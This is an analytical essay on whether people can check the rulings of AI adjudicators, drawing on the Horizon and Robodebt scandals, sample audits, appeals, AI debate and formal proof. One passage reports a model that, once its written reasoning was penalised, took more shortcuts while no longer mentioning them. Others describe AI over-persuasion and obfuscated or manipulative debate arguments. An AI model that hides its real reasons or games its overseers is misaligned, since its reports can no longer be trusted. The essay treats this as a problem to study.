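Suppose a court has tested its AI adjudicators carefully and found that they decide 98% of cases correctly. One of them rules that Maria's plot belongs to the last buyer. According to premise 4, she can't find out whether her case is among the 2% decided incorrectly.

To verify the ruling, Maria needs good grounds for believing it that don't rest wholly on the adjudicator's word. The ruling is accurate if the last buyer really does have the better claim, but Maria would see the same message on her screen if the ruling were wrong. She might trust the adjudicator because her friends do or because she has no choice, but she could do so even if it didn't deserve her trust.

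Transparency doesn't guarantee that a ruling can be verified. The developer could publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and Maria would learn nothing about her plot. Yet she can sometimes verify an answer from a secret process. If a program factors 8,633 into 89 times 97, she can check the result by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the program found them. Few legal rulings are this easy to check.

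The 98% figure is some evidence if someone other than the developer measured it, but the tests may not have included cases like Maria's.

### What Maria would have to check

A ruling depends on a record, findings of fact, a rule of law and enforcement. A mistake in any of them can cause an owner to lose her land.

| What to check | Question in Maria's case | Evidence from outside the adjudicator |
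|---|---|---|
| Record | Who owned the plot at 9:03? | A dated copy of the entry that someone else keeps |
| Facts | Did Maria authorise the sale? | Her agent's logs, her bank statements, her own testimony |
| Rule | Does an innocent buyer keep a stolen plot? | The published law, read by a lawyer |
| Enforcement | Has anyone carried out the ruling? | The current entry and a visit to the plot |

The last check is usually the easiest, since Maria can go and look. A lawyer can check the rule, provided the law doesn't change too quickly to read. The facts are the hardest to check, because most of the evidence about a deal between agents will be in logs that AI systems wrote. Even a court's records can be unreliable. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a software fault in the court service of England and Wales that made evidence disappear, or appear to,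 and says there was a cover-up.

A lawyer or a journalist can do the checking for Maria, but not by asking the same model for a second opinion. If one model is used to keep the register, weigh the evidence, interpret the law and confirm that the entry has changed, Maria's four checks all depend on that model and can't independently confirm one another.

### Whether human courts are any better

Most people who lose in court can't verify the result either. They can't afford a lawyer to go through the judgment, and nobody can look inside the judge's head. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a debate in which defenders of machine decisions often reply that the human mind is a black box too.

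A human court at least lets other people check its decisions. Appeal judges have their own training and temperament, so they are less likely to repeat a colleague's mistake. Hearings are usually open, so a reporter can notice that nobody asked the main witness an obvious question. People also tend to make mistakes that other people recognise, such as overlooking a document or favouring a friend. An AI adjudicator might rule against a tenant because she wrote "flat" instead of "apartment", and no one reading the file would think to look for that.

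These advantages protect people only if somebody uses them. Courts and tribunals in Britain and Australia had all of them and still let software that used no AI ruin thousands of people.

### Horizon

In the late 1990s the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told them to pay it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, or more than fifty a year, according to Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years they had convicted 90, or about eight a year, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996.

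Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that this rule be repealed, as the Post Office had wanted. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working, or, in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that "the computer is always right", unless there is evidence to the contrary.

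A sub-postmaster could hardly ever show that the computer was wrong, because the evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs and she saw only her own terminal. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a computer expert on her side and asked repeatedly for more of the system's data, but a jury convicted her in 2010 and she went to prison while pregnant. Even a good explanation might be ignored. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) records Lord Beamish's account of June Tooby, who used an earlier Post Office program called Capture. She defended herself and told the judge why she thought the program was wrong, but he dismissed the idea out of hand.

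The error surfaced because the victims found one another. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired forensic accountants, who reported problems in 2013. Then 555 people sued together, and their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single Act.

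Some of those convicted had probably stolen money, but after twenty years nobody could reliably tell which of them had. The government accepted this risk and asked anyone who claimed compensation under the Act to sign a statement of innocence.

The Horizon case is strong evidence that human courts can fail at verification for a long time. The judges and juries worked separately, but they all began with the same presumption, and each saw only one case. Their 900 convictions were therefore much weaker evidence of guilt than 900 independent findings would have been, just as seventeen copies of one model are a weaker jury than seventeen different models. But correcting the failure also depended on things a human system provides. Different people could challenge the evidence from outside, and a judge could order Fujitsu to hand over documents and rule that other judges had relied on bad data.

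### Reforming the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption "increasingly unfit" in a response that Computer Weekly quotes. Probable Futures, a group of academics, argued that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable.

The consultation closed in April 2025. In March 2026, with no outcome published, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti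 withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place.

It isn't clear that procedural rules can abolish the presumption that computers work correctly. In June 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because judges decide that under the common law. If the same applies to computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors disclose error logs but couldn't abolish the presumption.

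Ministers have resisted reform mainly because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, and proving that every phone and till works could bring the courts to a halt. That is a good argument against requiring proof every time, but Chakrabarti's version required it only after a reasonable challenge. In the debate, Lord Arbuthnot described a letter from the minister saying that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules, and he pointed out that their criminal courts still function.

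The government also argues that the presumption wasn't the main cause. As DIGIT reports, it blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption can stop people from misleading a court. That's partly right, since the Post Office might well have produced a witness to swear that Horizon was reliable. But without the presumption, the Post Office would have had to prove that reliability, which was the weak point in its case, and the defence would have had a stronger claim to see the logs.

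American judges are also moving slowly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held back proposed Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, May 2026).

If lawmakers also presumed that AI adjudicators work correctly, Maria would be in Misra's position. The ruling would stand unless she proved a malfunction, and the evidence she needed would belong to the company that ran the system. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it.

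### Robodebt

Horizon gave courts false facts. Australia's Robodebt scheme started with mostly accurate facts and applied a rule that wasn't the law.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. From 2015 the government used software that spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The software would have treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$200 a fortnight, she would seem to have received A$400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and would get a demand for A$5,200 that she didn't owe.

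She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Around 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million.

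Anyone who knew about the averaging could have repeated the calculation and got the same answer. That would have verified the arithmetic but missed the problem, which was that the law required each fortnight's actual income rather than an average.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal given to ministers omitted the warning. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials misled him about the lawyers' advice. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

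People who challenged their debts often won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it applied the ruling only to that person and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so later claimants couldn't easily find Carney's reasoning. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court, the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method. It didn't concede that such debts were unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

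So verification worked for the people who appealed, but it didn't protect the much larger number who paid without appealing. The operator of an AI adjudicator could leave the same gap by quietly refunding everyone who proves a mistake. To protect the others, somebody has to publish the successful challenges and be able to stop the system from repeating the mistake.

### Whether persuasive opinions are enough

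Judges normally explain their decisions, and AI adjudicators can too. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that society should accept an AI judge if its opinions are persuasive enough. He proposes a blind contest in which a program and several ordinary human judges write opinions, and a panel of experts compares them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human judge in the contest, regardless of how it works internally. Volokh uses persuasion as the test because hard cases have no agreed answer to check against, and because human judges also have to persuade people who can't see how they think.

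This test helps with verification because a reader can weigh a legal argument on its merits without trusting whoever wrote it. It works less well for facts. If an opinion says Maria's logs show that she approved the sale, a reader can't tell from the opinion alone whether they do. Similarly, the Quebec arbitrator's award cited cases that didn't exist, and a reader had to look them up to find out.

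A bigger problem is that AI systems may become too persuasive for the test to mean much. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Suppose a human judge and an AI adjudicator are each right in 90% of cases. The judge's opinions might persuade a careful reader 90% of the time when the ruling is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who finds one persuasive can then be about 95% confident in the ruling (0.81/0.85). If the AI's opinions persuade her 99% of the time when the ruling is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, a persuasive opinion should raise her confidence only from 90% to 90.4%, though she will probably feel much surer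 than that.

These figures are invented, and Volokh's experts should be harder to fool than a member of the public deciding whether to give to charity. The losing side could also have its own AI write a reply, which might expose a weak argument. But a panel that reads two brilliant and opposite opinions will have to go back to the documents to verify whether the right was respected.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

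An opinion can also leave out what decided the case. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose a few opinions from an AI adjudicator say that a tenant seems unreliable because her English is poor. If the developer penalises such remarks and they disappear, people reading the opinions can't tell whether the model has stopped marking tenants down for their English or has only stopped saying so.

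Google's result comes from one training run and concerns the working notes a model writes before it answers. A published opinion is further removed from the decision than those notes, so it is probably even weaker evidence of the model's real reasons. But if the opinion quotes a clause and names a document, Maria's lawyer can read both and decide whether they support the ruling, whatever the model's real reasons were.

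### The right to a human decision

If people can't verify what an AI adjudicator does, one answer is to give everyone a right to a human judge. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the arguments for such a right and found none of them convincing, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). On this view, a person's real interest is in a good decision. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

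Cox disagrees with both camps. She questions the usual argument for human judges, that a judge can explain herself and a machine can't. In her view, an explanation should give the reasons that actually produced the decision, and those same reasons should justify it. She argues that conscientious human judges often fail this test, because they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, and a rational response to that doubt doesn't appear in the opinion.

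Suppose, for example, that the judge in Maria's case thinks it 60% likely that the law should favour the last buyer and 40% likely that it should favour Maria. She also thinks that wrongly taking land from its owner is three times as bad as wrongly leaving a buyer to seek compensation. Ruling for the buyer has the higher expected wrong (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6), so the judge rules for Maria. She writes an opinion that gives the best legal arguments for Maria, all of which she believes, but leaves out that she found the buyer's arguments slightly stronger.

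Cox's argument is a problem for anyone who wants to know a judge's true reasons, but less of one for verification, because Maria's opponent can check the published arguments against the law without knowing about the judge's doubts.

Cox argues against Huq that a right to a better decision assumes people know what "better" means. Developers usually have to build an objective into a machine in advance. If they simply choose the view that seems most likely to be right, they ignore how bad it would be to be wrong. In the example, an AI adjudicator with the 60% view built in would rule for the buyer every time, and if that view is mistaken, every owner in Maria's position would lose her land.

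For Cox the important question is how much to settle at once. Society could choose one rule for a million cases, or let a judge think again in each case, or on each issue within a case. These choices can lead to opposite results, as the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager showed for courts with several judges. Suppose Maria gets her plot back only if the authority was forged and the last buyer was careless, and three judges disagree:

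| Judge | Forged? | Buyer careless? | Who gets the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | Maria |
| Second | yes | no | buyer |
| Third | no | yes | buyer |

If they vote on the result, the buyer wins by two to one. If they vote on each question separately, a majority finds forgery and a majority finds carelessness, so Maria wins.

Cox says she doesn't know the general answer. She thinks fixed rules suit self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate, whereas courts may exist partly to confront hard cases. That is a reason to keep people deciding new kinds of dispute, but it hardly applies to thousands of claims about the same faulty update. Meliniotis (2026) goes further in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, which considers whether English law should enforce a fully autonomous AI system's decision in a construction dispute. He argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible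 judgment, which would mean that even a perfectly accurate and checkable machine would not be adjudicating.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already gives people a limited right to a human decision. They have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, permitted by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that a company could use it even when a human could have made the decision.

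A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

In 2025 the court considered a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to know which of her data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, which would give her something to check. If the company says that one more year at the same address would have changed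 the answer, she can look for a neighbour who has lived there a year longer and find out whether the operator gave him a contract.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and it treats many arbitration tools the same way. Developers of these systems must keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act's preamble says that AI can support judges but must not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". An amendment has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

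Article 22 protects only human beings, so a company whose agent loses to another company's agent can't use it. It also lets many people sign the protection away. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* has a category for entitlements that the holder may not sell, and *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) would in effect add a human hearing to that category. The chapter argues that courts shouldn't accept contracts that replace due process with automated rulings, because companies shouldn't induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights. That argument is stronger for disputes over a home or a wage than for disputes over a 30-cent purchase.

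A right to human review on request works only while few people request it, and an AI agent could file a request every time its owner loses. In the earlier example, where transactions rise a thousandfold, judges could review at most one dispute in 100,000.

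## Methods by which people could check AI rulings

If judges can review only one dispute in 100,000, most people who lose before an AI adjudicator will never get a second hearing. But by reviewing a random sample, judges can still estimate how often the adjudicators are wrong. People could also let the losers choose which rulings to check, have AI advocates argue against each other, narrow a disagreement to one small step, or ask for a proof that a simple program can test. Premise 4, that people cannot check AI rulings well enough, holds only for disputes that all these methods miss.

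### Auditing a random sample

Suppose AI adjudicators issue 100 million rulings a year. Judges pick 299 at random and go through each as carefully as if they were hearing the case themselves. If 1% of all the rulings are wrong, the chance that all 299 are right is

*0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 5%.*

If the judges find no mistakes in 299 reviews, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rulings are wrong. As with the UN commission's samples, the total number of rulings hardly matters, so 299 reviews would also be enough for 100 billion rulings. When no review finds a mistake, the highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of reviews.

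A 1% error rate across 100 million rulings would affect a million people. To show that fewer than one ruling in a million is wrong, judges would need to review about three million rulings and find no errors. Two thousand judges reviewing 500 rulings each per year would take about three years.

Judges would estimate an AI adjudicator's error rate by reviewing a random sample of its rulings. They would not require a flawless record, because even an adjudicator that is right 98% of the time would almost never get through 299 reviews without a mistake. If judges found 20 mistakes in 1,000 rulings, the true error rate would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%. A litigant would then know how far to trust a typical ruling, but not whether their own was wrong.

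A low average error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 writes in a dialect that the model misreads, and it wrongly rules against all of them. That would be 10,000 wrong rulings a year, but a sample of 299 would have only a 3% chance of including even one. Judges could take a separate sample from each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the same approximation works for subgroups when researchers look for drug side effects by age or sex. With 1,000 groups, though, judges would have to review 299,000 rulings, and someone would have to identify each group beforehand.

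If auditors sample rulings at random, a dishonest operator could take advantage by rigging only the hundred most valuable land disputes each year, which is one ruling in a million. Auditors can make that much harder by sampling dollars instead, so that a $10 million dispute is a million times as likely to be picked as a $10 one. If 299 randomly chosen dollars all belong to correct rulings, wrong rulings probably affect less than 1% of the money. Sampling dollars would leave small claims almost unexamined, so a court would need to sample rulings as well.

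Someone outside the adjudicator's control must draw the sample. If the adjudicator could identify in advance the 299 rulings the judges would read, it could decide those well and the others badly. Election officials face a similar problem with vote-counting machines. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* describes a public meeting where officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to generate a random number for choosing which ballots to audit. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) reports that Georgia also rolled dice in public in May 2026. A court could publish a digital fingerprint of every ruling before rolling the dice, so that nobody could change a selected ruling without detection. Maria could check that the published list included her own ruling.

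The reviewers need independence too. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over American veterans' benefits, had its own lawyers check a random 5% of draft decisions, and it told Congress that 91% to 95% were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions in which those lawyers had found no error, the cases came back to the agency nearly three-quarters of the time, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. The error rate for all decisions is probably lower, because veterans presumably appeal the weakest ones, and a case may come back because the board explained its decision badly.

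Stronger evidence comes from *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), in which Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared decisions that the lawyers checked with those they didn't. Across nearly 600,000 cases, they found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how many decisions veterans appealed or how many were sent back. They concluded that this was probably by design, because the board's goal of a high accuracy score conflicted with correcting errors. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the board hadn't fully assessed the causes of common errors.

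### When the auditor can't recognise a mistake

This arithmetic assumes that a judge who reads a wrong ruling will notice the mistake. If judges notice only half of the mistakes, they need about 600 clean reviews instead of 299 to show that fewer than 1% of rulings are wrong. If they notice one mistake in a hundred, they need about 30,000, and if they notice none, no number of reviews would be enough.

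False alarms make this worse. Disease surveys have the same difficulty with imperfect tests, and *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives a formula that also fits an audit:

*expected objections = N × [a + (b − a) × p]*

Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 AI rulings, objecting to 2% of the correct ones and catching 20% of the wrong ones. They would make about 20 objections if every ruling were right and about 22 if 1% were wrong. Chance alone moves the count by four or five, so the audit can't distinguish a perfect adjudicator from one whose 1% error rate wrongs a million people a year.

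A court can estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by adding some rulings it knows are wrong to the ones they check. If they catch 30 out of 50, it can adjust its error count for the mistakes they miss. But people would probably plant familiar kinds of mistake, and an AI adjudicator might make mistakes that people don't recognise. Reviewers who use an assistant built on the adjudicator's model may also miss mistakes that the assistant and the adjudicator share.

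### Appeals to people

A landowner knows whether she authorised the sale of her plot, but an auditor doesn't. Her appeal can therefore expose a mistake that affects only one person in a million, which a random sample of rulings would almost certainly miss. However, appeals work only if people with good cases bring them.

American health insurance has unusually detailed figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's Medicare coverage, require advance approval for many treatments. They made 52.8 million such decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

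That means about 380,000 appeals succeeded, while 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and all the unchallenged refusals were right, insurers were wrong in about 9% of refusals. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure is 81%. Some reversals may not reflect a mistake, since the original request may have lacked a document, as KFF, a health research organisation, points out. A high reversal rate is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't reliably show how large the problem is. Reviewing a random sample of the unchallenged refusals would narrow the range, as it would for YouTube's undisputed claims.

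Reversal rates are more useful for deciding which rulings to check. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* describes a government report that found insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals to authorize admissions to skilled nursing facilities. An auditor with time for a thousand reviews would do well to start with those refusals.

A low reversal rate doesn't prove the first decisions were good. Among the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals against refusals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold through the federal marketplace (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically checks every refusal the insurer upholds. Federal inspectors suggest this makes insurers take the first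 appeal more seriously, which may explain part of the difference. An AI adjudicator could have a reversal rate close to zero if another copy of it heard the appeals.

Waiting for an appeal can be worse than losing it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals once had about 90 judges deciding about 50,000 cases a year, with more than 425,000 pending. Veterans' disputes took seven years on average to resolve. In one quarter of 2016, 7% of the cases the benefits agency counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died.

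If AI agents appealed every loss, the queues would be far longer. A court could discourage weak appeals by requiring a deposit that it returns to winners. With $200 at stake and a $50 deposit, an appeal is worth bringing only if the chance of winning is above 20% (since 0.2 × $200 = 0.8 × $50). An agent that estimates its chances well would drop most hopeless appeals, perhaps more reliably than an angry person would. The court would have to waive the deposit for people who couldn't afford it, and having a person hear an appeal over a 30-cent payment wouldn't make sense with any deposit.

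### Opposed AI advocates

A judge who hears an appeal may face more evidence than she can read. In 2018, the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate that might help. Two equally capable AI systems, both trained to win, defend opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The method assumes that it's harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

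Suppose one advocate claims that Maria authorised the sale, because her agent's key signed it. The other replies that someone had replaced the key two minutes earlier. The first says Maria had scheduled the replacement as a routine update. The judge can now check Maria's calendar for a single entry instead of reading a million lines of logs.

Irving and his colleagues proved that, in principle, debate can lead a judge with limited computing power to the right answer on problems far too hard for her to solve, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that she would need to read very little. One debater writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with a billion simple steps, the judge reads 33 bits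 (ones and zeros), about 30 to find the step and three to check it.

These proofs assume that the honest debater can find the mistake. A dishonest debater could split the claim that Maria authorised the sale into 1,000 smaller claims about computer records, chosen so that one is false but neither side can tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It arose naturally in experiments in 2020, although *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found little sign of it when people debated in ordinary language.

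Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. The honest side now only estimates how likely each small claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one, and its opponent has to point to an estimate that is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimating side wins.

The new rules reject some correct arguments because their conclusions depend too heavily on small differences in how likely each claim is. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true. If each is 99% likely, the whole argument is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, that drops to 36%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting such arguments as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the aim is to train an AI system. In court, however, rejecting a true claim also wrongs someone,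 so it would matter a great deal whether Maria or the buyer had the burden of proof.

### What happens when people judge debates

Experiments with human judges show a modest benefit from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on little-known technologies with 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

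| Experiment | Help from AI | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the single adviser didn't. Even after the debate, 42% of the judges in the newer experiment chose the wrong one of two answers. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Having a weaker AI model judge to save human time wouldn't be safe either, since most of the models Carro and colleagues tried didn't improve significantly and some got worse.

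Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or bad logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% could tell which side had used the manipulative style.

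Speaking order mattered more. People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Showing each order to half of a jury would be fair to both sides, but the two figures average only 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points show that such tricks can work but don't measure how often advocates would find them. More encouragingly, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

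A judge in court might do better than these volunteers, because she could demand documents and question both sides at length. Carro and colleagues recount that debate has helped most in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and a judge given a million lines of logs is in a similar position. But real advocates may be much stronger than the models in these experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

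It's also unclear whether debate works better than simply asking a good model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people did no better with special aids than by freely consulting a strong model. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges had done better than that approach with a leading model.

Suppose an AI adjudicator gets 980 of 1,000 rulings right, and judges who watch a debate about each ruling are right 70% of the time. The judges will object to 14 of the 20 wrong rulings, but also to 294 of the correct ones. If the court always adopted their view, accuracy would fall from 98% to 70%. The court could instead use their objections to decide which cases get a full hearing. It would then hold 308 hearings instead of 1,000 and still have a chance to correct 14 of the 20 mistakes.

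The sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes each. A judge who works 1,700 hours a year could get through about 9,300 of them, which is nearly nineteen times the 500 cases in the earlier examples but well short of a thousandfold increase.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Some disputes don't need a persuasive advocate because both sides can run the same program. Some blockchains have outside operators do most of their computing and post only the results. Anyone who gets a different result can object during a challenge window. Repeating the whole calculation on the blockchain would be too expensive, so the two sides use a procedure called bisection to find the exact point where their calculations differ.

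Suppose a court uses a program that takes a billion steps to divide a compensation fund. The operator says Maria should get $380, but her agent ran the program and got $412.

1. Each side publishes a fingerprint of the computer's memory halfway through the calculation.
2. If the fingerprints match, the two sides agree about the first half, so the disagreement starts in the second. If they differ, it starts in the first.
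3. They do the same with the half that contains the disagreement, then with half of that, and so on.
4. After 30 rounds only one step is left, because halving a billion 30 times gives about one.
5. A referee carries out that step and sees who was right.

The last step might be a single multiplication, which Maria could check herself. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) describes a version in which the program that carries out this step is only 400 lines long, and a side that stops responding loses. Maria doesn't need most of the other claimants to be vigilant. *Specular* (2022) explains that one honest participant who stays active can stop a false result. But if nobody checks before the window closes, the false result becomes final.

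Bisection is quick enough for many purposes. If each round may take up to an hour, the money stays locked up for at most 30 hours. Alternatively, the operator could attach a mathematical proof that the whole calculation is correct, so nobody has to challenge it. According to *Dave* (2024), it would take a supercomputer to produce such a proof for a calculation that an ordinary laptop can handle.

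The procedure requires rules so complete that any two computers following them always get the same answer from the same data. The two sides must also be able to extract the computer's state after every instruction, according to *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025). *AGNT2* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, wouldn't allow large disputes to begin until a test had shown that the data was available. Nobody had built that part of the design when the paper came out.

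Most legal questions don't meet these conditions. Two honest people can read the same law and the same evidence and still disagree about whether a buyer was careless. In principle, a court could apply bisection to the AI adjudicator by publishing the model and fixing every random choice it makes. Maria could then establish that this model produced this ruling from this file. That would expose an operator who had secretly swapped the result, but a wrong ruling could still pass the test, as Robodebt's unlawful averages would have.

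### Machine-checked proof and law written as code

In mathematics, people can already rely on long AI proofs that nobody has read in full. Somebody writes the theorem in a precise language such as Lean, and an AI system writes the proof. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, a small trusted part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against a short list of logical rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, even if the proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines and the AI that wrote it is unreliable or dishonest.

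People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended. *EconCSLib* (2026) notes that someone who can read Lean may be able to do this fairly quickly. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each formal assumption next to the sentence it translates, so a paper's author can confirm the assumptions without reading the proof. Of the 29 results in one paper, the tool proved 20 and refuted two that could not be repaired, so this kind of checking also catches human mistakes.

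Tax law suits this approach well because much of it is already arithmetic. For example, Americans can deduct state and local taxes from their taxable income up to a limit. For most taxpayers in 2025, the limit was $40,000, minus 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 could deduct up to $25,000. *Law And Order* (2026) presents an AI-based system that turned the rules behind 26 tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. The program was right on every test return in a set that accountants had written separately. The best language model working alone got 66%.

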